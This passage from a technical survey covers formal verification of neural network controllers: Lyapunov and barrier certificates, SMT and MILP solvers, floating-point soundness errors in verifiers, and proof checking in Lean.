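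The third system is a pendulum with errors of up to 0.01 in the measured rates of change. The proof covers every plant that fits the data, for angles of up to 3.14 radians either side of upright and speeds of up to 2. More data makes this proof harder, because the assumed bound on the total measurement error grows with the square root of the number of samples. The bound is 0.1 for the 50 samples in the main experiment and 0.45 for 1,000 samples, the most for which Hu and colleagues could certify stability.

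### Exact answers for polynomial networks

If the plant and the Lyapunov function V are both polynomial, an exact solver can replace dReal. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses the activation function σ(z) = z² and checks the Lyapunov conditions with Z3. The networks have no constant terms, so V(0) = 0 automatically.

Z3 needs no δ, so the query can use the condition x ≠ 0 instead of excluding a ball around the equilibrium. A proof then covers every state up to the equilibrium, and every counterexample is real. The plants tested have no control input, so the method as tested proves the stability of a given system and does not train a policy.

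One example is x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, which is stable from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere. On a disc of radius 100, a network with two neurons learned a valid Lyapunov function after three rounds and two counterexamples.

This case is simple enough to solve by hand. With V = x² + cy²,

V' = −2x² + 2x²y − 2cy².

For a fixed x, this is largest at y = x²/(2c), where it equals x⁴/(2c) − 2x². This maximum is negative for every non-zero x with x² < 4c, so V works on a disc of radius R if c is larger than R²/4. A radius of 100 needs c > 2,500. The certified region is then the largest sublevel set inside the disc, an ellipse that extends 100 in x but only 2 in y and covers 2% of the disc's area.

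Abate and colleagues compared their method with Chang and colleagues' loop on four polynomial systems with two or three state variables, restricted to non-negative states. Chang's loop succeeded on states between 0.1 and 1 from the origin and timed out on larger regions. Abate's polynomial networks reached radii between 100 and 1,000 and were faster on three of the four systems. In the largest difference, they took 0.3 seconds and Chang's loop took 54.

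With one hidden layer of squared neurons, V is a sum of squares of linear functions, which is a quadratic form. For two state variables, it has three coefficients whether the network has 2 neurons or 200, so extra neurons may help training but do not enlarge the set of possible Lyapunov functions. A second layer enlarges that set because V then has degree four, but Z3 usually timed out on those networks when the radius was 100 or more.

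Fossil extends this approach to other activation functions and to controllers. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a version that trains a policy and its proof together. Fossil uses Z3 for polynomials and dReal, cvc5 or iSAT3 for other functions. It can also prove properties other than stability.

### Safety instead of stability

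Often the property of interest is that a system never enters some unsafe set, and a barrier certificate proves this. It is a function B such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- B'(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to cross the surface B = 0 with B rising, which the third condition forbids.

In the running example, suppose the system starts within 0.7 of zero and any state more than 0.8 from zero is unsafe. The function B = x² − 0.5 meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, because B' is −1.08 at x = ±0.707, where B is zero. The proof does not concern the equilibrium, so it needs no excluded ball and δ is not a problem. The policy with four neurons is unstable at zero, but it passes the same check because it equals −2x at those two points, so it is also safe in this sense.

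Fossil builds more complex properties from three parts, which Edwards and colleagues call "arrive", "avoid" and "remain". For example, a certificate can prove that every trajectory from a given starting set reaches a goal set, avoids an unsafe set on the way, and then never leaves a final set around the goal. For one of its stability certificates, the engineer specifies the starting states in advance, instead of finding the region of attraction afterwards as is usual. The proof must then show that some sublevel set contains all of these states.

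Bounded model checking is more direct and needs no V or B. It encodes the first k steps of the closed loop as one formula, with a copy of the policy and the plant for every step, and a solver checks whether any run of that length reaches an unsafe state. In 2015, researchers used iSAT3 to apply it to a neural cart-pole controller. Much like dReal, iSAT3 combines case splitting with interval propagation.

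An unsat answer from bounded model checking rules out unsafe states only within the k steps checked. In the running example with steps of length 2, starting states between 0.9 and 1, and unsafe states beyond 1.5, the state after one step is between −1.32 and −1.13, so the one-step formula is unsat. After two steps, every starting state leads to an unsafe state. The formulas also grow quickly with k. Ten steps of this two-neuron policy contain 20 ReLU neurons, which have about a million combinations of active and inactive, though the solver can rule most of them out immediately.

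A different approach from 2024 proves safety for unlimited time by combining a network verifier with differential dynamic logic, a system of proof rules for programs that interact with differential equations. A person uses the logic to prove that the plant stays safe as long as every action lies within certain limits, which may depend on the state. The verifier then checks that the policy always respects those limits. The limits are usually polynomials in the state and the action, but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the method breaks the polynomial query into linear ones.

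For the running example, suppose the state must stay between −1 and 1. It is enough that u ≤ −0.9 whenever x is between 0.9 and 1, because then x' ≤ sin 1 − 0.9 ≈ −0.06 and the state moves inwards. Symmetrically, u must be at least 0.9 whenever x is between −1 and −0.9. Verifying the network on the upper side means checking that −2x never exceeds −0.9 for x between 0.9 and 1. This holds, and the query involves neither a sine nor time. These limits can be too strict. For example, the policy u = −0.95x violates them at x = 0.9 but still keeps the state within the interval.

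Some verified properties do not involve motion. Serrano and colleagues used dReal to check an accuracy bound for their lane-marker network. This bound does not show that a car using the estimate stays in its lane, but it could serve as one step in such a proof, with the estimation error treated as a disturbance. In the running example, if the policy read its state with an error of up to 0.25, the action would be off by up to 0.5, and V = x² would still fall at every distance above about 0.48.

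### Policies trained for reward, then checked

Policies trained by reinforcement learning are often checked by testing sampled states. Long and colleagues took policies already trained with PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) or TD-MPC and trained a stability certificate for each without changing the policy.

An ordinary Lyapunov function is hard to learn for swinging up a pendulum whose motor can produce only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, so natural measures of distance from the upright state rise and fall during the swing-up. Long and colleagues therefore require only that a weighted average of the function V over the next M steps be lower than its current value. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V may go from 1 to 1.5 and then to 0.8, because the weighted average is (0.4 × 1.5 + 1.6 × 0.8)/2 = 0.94.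 This relaxed condition still proves asymptotic stability, and an ordinary Lyapunov function can be built from V.

Their V is the policy's learned value function plus a correction network. In the earlier linear example, averaging over two steps lowers the recipe's limit on the discount factor γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to the true limit of 1/3.

With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 pendulum test states for all three policies. With M = 20, it held at all one million test states of a cart-pole swing-up for the SAC and TD-MPC policies. Zero failures among a million random samples implies, with 95% confidence, that violations occupy less than about three millionths of the state space. In four dimensions, a violating region could span 4% of each variable's range and still fit within that limit. These tests are good evidence that a policy usually works,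 but they do not prove that it always does.

A formal proof would take a lot of computation because the formula contains a copy of the policy and the plant for each of the M steps. Long and colleagues say that verifying reinforcement learning policies together with learned certificates and weights is still computationally challenging with existing tools.

Learning a Lyapunov function during training does not by itself produce a proof either. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces versions of SAC and PPO that learn a Lyapunov function alongside the policy, and evaluates them by counting violations of the decrease condition along simulated trajectories. The new version of SAC had the fewest violations of the three methods compared, but still had some.

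### Policies trained together with their proof

When the policy can still change, training can make it easier to verify. Long and colleagues also trained policies and certificates together and verified them with α,β-CROWN, here using a certificate condition with at most three steps and fixed weights. Using three steps instead of the usual one roughly doubled the certified volume for a pendulum, from 43 to 90, and increased it by about 10% for path tracking and for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Verification took longer because the tool has to bound every intermediate state.

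*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also uses α,β-CROWN, and presents it as a replacement for dReal, the usual choice in earlier work. The verification excludes a small sublevel set of V around the origin instead of a box, which gives some guarantee about the system's behavior inside that set.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) shows how far a policy may have to change before anyone can verify it. The starting point is a benchmark in which PPO trains a network to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. Three changes made verification manageable:

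- Each of the two hidden layers shrank from 256 neurons to 20.
- ReLU replaced tanh, because the verifier accepts only piecewise-linear networks.
- The initial distance between the spacecraft fell from 150 metres to 5.

The certificate proves that the spacecraft reaches the goal in a finite number of steps without entering an unsafe state. It applies only to a network with 40 hidden neurons over the last few metres, and the original benchmark policy remains unverified.

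The small PPO policy for path tracking that Wu and colleagues verified follows the same pattern. dReal would have accepted the original docking policy's tanh neurons without modification, but it might not have finished, since it timed out in the 2026 tests by Wei and colleagues.

### How often the search for a proof fails

Each of these proofs is complete for the network it covers, however many attempts came before it. But they cannot show how likely the next attempt is to succeed, because few publications report how many attempts failed.

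The training loop runs until dReal returns unsat and then reports the network that passed, so failures are left out of the results. Chang, Zhou, Hu and their colleagues report one successful result per system and do not say how many runs ended without one. If a method worked on one run in ten, a researcher who tried ten random seeds would still have a 65% chance of getting at least one proof to publish.

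Abate and colleagues come closest to showing systematically where failures occur. They tried 11 network shapes on six region sizes for the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, and 15 of the 66 combinations timed out. One of the 36 combinations with a single hidden layer timed out, compared with 14 of the 30 with two. These failures depend on their limits of 30 seconds per check and 100 rounds of training.

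Work on reinforcement learning has a similar gap. The cart-pole results of Long and colleagues leave out the PPO policy because it fails to stabilise the system from some starting states. This is sensible, since no certificate for the whole region can exist for such a policy, but it means the 100% in their results covers only policies that already worked.

Even a published failure is hard to interpret. If the loop times out, the policy may be unstable, training may have found a poor V for a stable policy, or the solver may be too slow. Wei and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by giving several solvers the same trained networks. On the two pendulum runs where dReal timed out, the other tools finished in seconds, so dReal caused those timeouts.

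## Whether the solver's answer can itself be trusted

An unsat answer is exact in theory, but the program that produces it rounds numbers and may contain bugs. Anyone can check a reported violation by evaluating the formula at the state the solver returned. An unsat answer comes with no such state, so a wrong unsat answer is much harder to notice.

### Rounding outwards

Computers keep a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three and a network's output were 100 + 0.4 − 100, the computer would store 100.4 as 100, subtract 100 and get 0, although the true value is 0.4. A verifier that relied on this result would wrongly certify that the output stays below 0.2.

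Directed rounding prevents this by computing each result twice, rounding down for a lower bound and up for an upper bound. This widens the interval but never excludes the true value. Here, 100.4 rounds down to 100, which gives a lower bound of 0, and up to 101, which gives an upper bound of 1. Because the upper bound is above 0.2, the verifier does not certify the property.

Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision (about seven decimal digits) and 1 in double precision (about sixteen). Rounding also affects the bounds of a query. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a sound solver has to start the running example's box slightly below it.

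Rounding can change the solver's answer only when the margin is about as small as the rounding error. In the last box of the worked example, the upper bound on sin x − 2x was −0.0444. With three digits and outward rounding, the bound becomes 0.156 − 0.2 = −0.044, and the solver still discards the box.

### Which verifiers round safely

dReal does its interval arithmetic in double precision and accounts for rounding errors, using two libraries called IBEX and CAPD, according to Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*.

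MILP solvers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and accept solutions that violate a constraint by less than some tolerance. This causes at worst a false alarm. The risk of a false proof comes from results close to the limit. If a solver reports that the largest V' in a region is −10⁻⁷, but its constraints and arithmetic may be off by 10⁻⁶, the true maximum could be positive. A proof therefore needs a margin well above the tolerance. Szász and colleagues also mention a 2021 attack that exploited numerical errors inside a verifier's MILP solver.

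Tsao and Talbot compared Gurobi with IBEX on six trigonometric equations in six unknown angles. IBEX returned 16 tiny boxes, each guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six angles fell outside the closest box, and they conclude that Gurobi cannot guarantee sound solutions. But the misses were only about 10⁻¹⁴, and the task was to find a solution, not to prove that none exists. The test shows that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it does not show Gurobi producing a false proof.

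Verifiers that run on GPUs usually cannot control the rounding direction. PyRAT, for example, rounds outwards on a CPU, but its GPU version relies on the PyTorch library, which has no setting for rounding direction. Outward rounding also slows PyRAT down because the processor must keep switching direction. With outward rounding and five minutes per query, PyRAT settled one of nine test queries.

### Certified but false

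In 2020, Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradict a verifier's claims about an image classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input never change the predicted class (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*). The claims were wrong because the verifier had neglected floating-point error.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near given inputs and to classify correctly everywhere else around them. They discarded any point that strong attacks, including a gradient search with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starts, could find. This left 206 hidden violations, so a verifier that certifies any of these cases is wrong.

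They gave four tools 100 seconds per case, and three of them certified false properties:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. When they split the input region instead of the neurons, they certified seven and four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 false properties across three networks, one with tanh neurons and two vision transformers. The 2024 version certified none, but it does not support transformers.
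- PyRAT certified none.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug, not from rounding. Both use the same library to compute bounds, and its code handled pooling windows as if they always moved by their own width. The developers have since fixed this. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect its link to Gurobi's quadratic solver.

Competitions usually check verifiers by comparing their answers. This cannot reveal an error in code that the verifiers share, and it fails when only one tool reaches an answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every case in a transformer benchmark, and no other tool had a counterexample. The organisers later found that result unsound. The competition now includes cases with planted violations, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes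 that any unsat answer on them probably means a bug.

Policies rarely use pooling, so the library's bug would seldom have affected control problems. But these tests include no plant dynamics, so they provide no evidence about how reliably the same tools handle sines or the gradient of V.

Exact solvers have bugs too. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports 184 soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4, found by swapping operators in test formulas for others of the same type. In one case, CVC4 returned unsat for a formula containing a square root, although any negative number satisfies the formula. The cause was an invalid simplification rule, not rounding.

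### Continuous constraint programming

Tsao and Talbot argue that network verifiers should adopt the methods of continuous constraint programming, which solves equations and inequalities over real variables much as dReal's interval constraint propagation does, with outward rounding at every step. Their prototype, JET, runs this arithmetic on graphics processors. If a box shrinks to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision, JET sets it aside and returns "unknown" unless it finds a violation elsewhere.

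The 2026 test of JET, described earlier, used nine cases from a 100-case competition benchmark for checking correctness. It classes the networks as small, medium or large without giving neuron counts, and it gives the time limit but no solving times. It also disabled the searches for violations that most verifiers run first, so that the results would depend on each tool's proof method.

JET's two counterexamples, which NeuralSAT and Marabou also found, came from small networks. α,β-CROWN returned unsat for both networks on a CPU and for one of them on a GPU. PyRAT returned unsat for both on a GPU, while its safe version timed out on both.

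These are wrong answers, but α,β-CROWN made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used its search for violations and a MILP solver. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. This is plausible for PyRAT, but their test does not separate rounding from ordinary bugs. JET gave no wrong answers, but it returned no unsat answers, so the test could not have revealed a wrong unsat answer.

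### dReal's proofs and their checker

*Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) describes a serious numerical error that dReal's developers ran into while building the solver. The version of the standard C library shipped with Ubuntu 12.10 returned a value larger than 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592) when rounding upwards. The correct value is about −0.65. Such an error is harmless if it only widens an interval, but if it moves a bound inward, it could exclude every true solution.

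They responded by making dReal write a proof that a simpler program can check. The proof is a tree, and each step of interval constraint propagation becomes a step in it. In the running example, the tree would have five leaves, one for each box without a solution. Each leaf is a claim such as "sin x − 2x is negative for every x between 0.325 and 0.55", which the checker confirms with basic interval arithmetic. The remaining steps state that the boxes together cover the whole range from 0.1 to 1, which the checker confirms by comparing the boxes' endpoints. Neither check depends on how dReal chose the boxes.

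If the checker cannot confirm a claim about a box, it splits the box and sends the pieces back to dReal for a more detailed proof. This loop may never end. Gao and colleagues gave dReal five minutes on each of 916 inequalities from the computer proof of Kepler's conjecture. dReal returned unsat for 107, and the checker validated 72 of those proofs. It failed on about 30 because the proofs were too large or the loop produced too many pieces. Those failures do not show that the answers were wrong.

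Checking a proof often took far longer than solving the problem. For one polynomial inequality in six variables, dReal took 1.7 seconds and the checker took 204 seconds. The proof had more than two million lines.

dReal's homepage still has instructions for the `--proof` option and the checker script. The current release of dReal, 4.21.06.2, does not list a proof option among its command-line options. Users of this version get an unsat answer with nothing to check, unless they go back to an older one.

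No published study appears to document a wrong unsat answer from the current version. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of the audits above tested dReal.

### Proofs that another program can check

dReal seems to have lost the ability to output proofs, but other solvers are gaining it. For example, in *Unsatisfiability Proofs in the Yices 2 SMT Solver*, Bertalanic (2025) added proof output to the part of Yices that handles non-linear arithmetic, and an external tool checks the proofs.

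Proof assistants such as Lean offer stronger assurance because a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. *DSLean* (2026) translates proofs from Gappa, an interval arithmetic tool, into Lean. *TorchLean* (2026) checks bound propagation certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN, which list the bounds for every operation in the network. Its checker repeats the calculation in Lean and accepts a certificate only if the bounds hold.

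*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) combines SMT solvers with Lean. A language model proposes a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, and often a policy, as a short formula rather than a neural network. An SMT solver or Lean then checks each condition. The system treats δ-sat as inconclusive and passes those conditions to Lean. It verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 22 whose certificates SMT solvers alone left unresolved.

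One example is a two-variable plant with a cosine, where the state may be anywhere in the plane. dReal needs bounded variables, Z3 and Yices do not support the cosine, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. A language model produced a successful Lean proof on its third attempt.

But the system also accepts an unsat answer from Z3, cvc5, Yices or dReal as final, so the guarantee for those conditions still depends on the solver's code being correct. A Lean proof does not have this weakness, and for the running example it could be nearly as short as the one-line hand proof.

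### The network that actually runs

A perfect proof about a network over the real numbers can still be false for the network on the robot, which computes in floating point. Consider this version of the running example's policy:

u = 20,000,000 − 2·ReLU(x + 10,000,000).

Over the real numbers, the policy's action equals −2x for every state of interest, so V' is negative from 0.1 to 1, and a solver with double-precision intervals can prove this. But single precision has no numbers between 10,000,000 and 10,000,001, so at x = 0.3 the neuron outputs 10,000,000 and the action is 0 instead of −0.6. The state drifts away from zero until it reaches 0.5, where the action jumps to −2 and pushes it back. The state therefore hovers around 0.5 and never reaches zero.

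An attacker could build such a policy, though nobody would train one by accident. Szász and colleagues constructed networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Floating-point addition can give different results in different orders, and parallel hardware may change the order from run to run. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network runs in floating point.

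A more direct approach is to verify the network's code, including its floating-point operations, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). This is still very hard for general software verifiers. None of the eight tools tested on 912 tasks proved more than 76 properties. One tool, PeSCo, certified between 10 and 27 false properties, depending on the model used for the mathematical functions.

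For an ordinary policy, a margin in the proof can cover the difference. Each single-precision operation is off by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its result, so 200 operations on numbers no larger than 1 add up to an error of about 0.00001. The running example tolerates an error ten thousand times larger, 0.1 in the action, at every state from 0.1 to 1. The same estimate also reveals the problem with the manipulated policy, since a single rounding error on a number near 20 million can be as large as 1.
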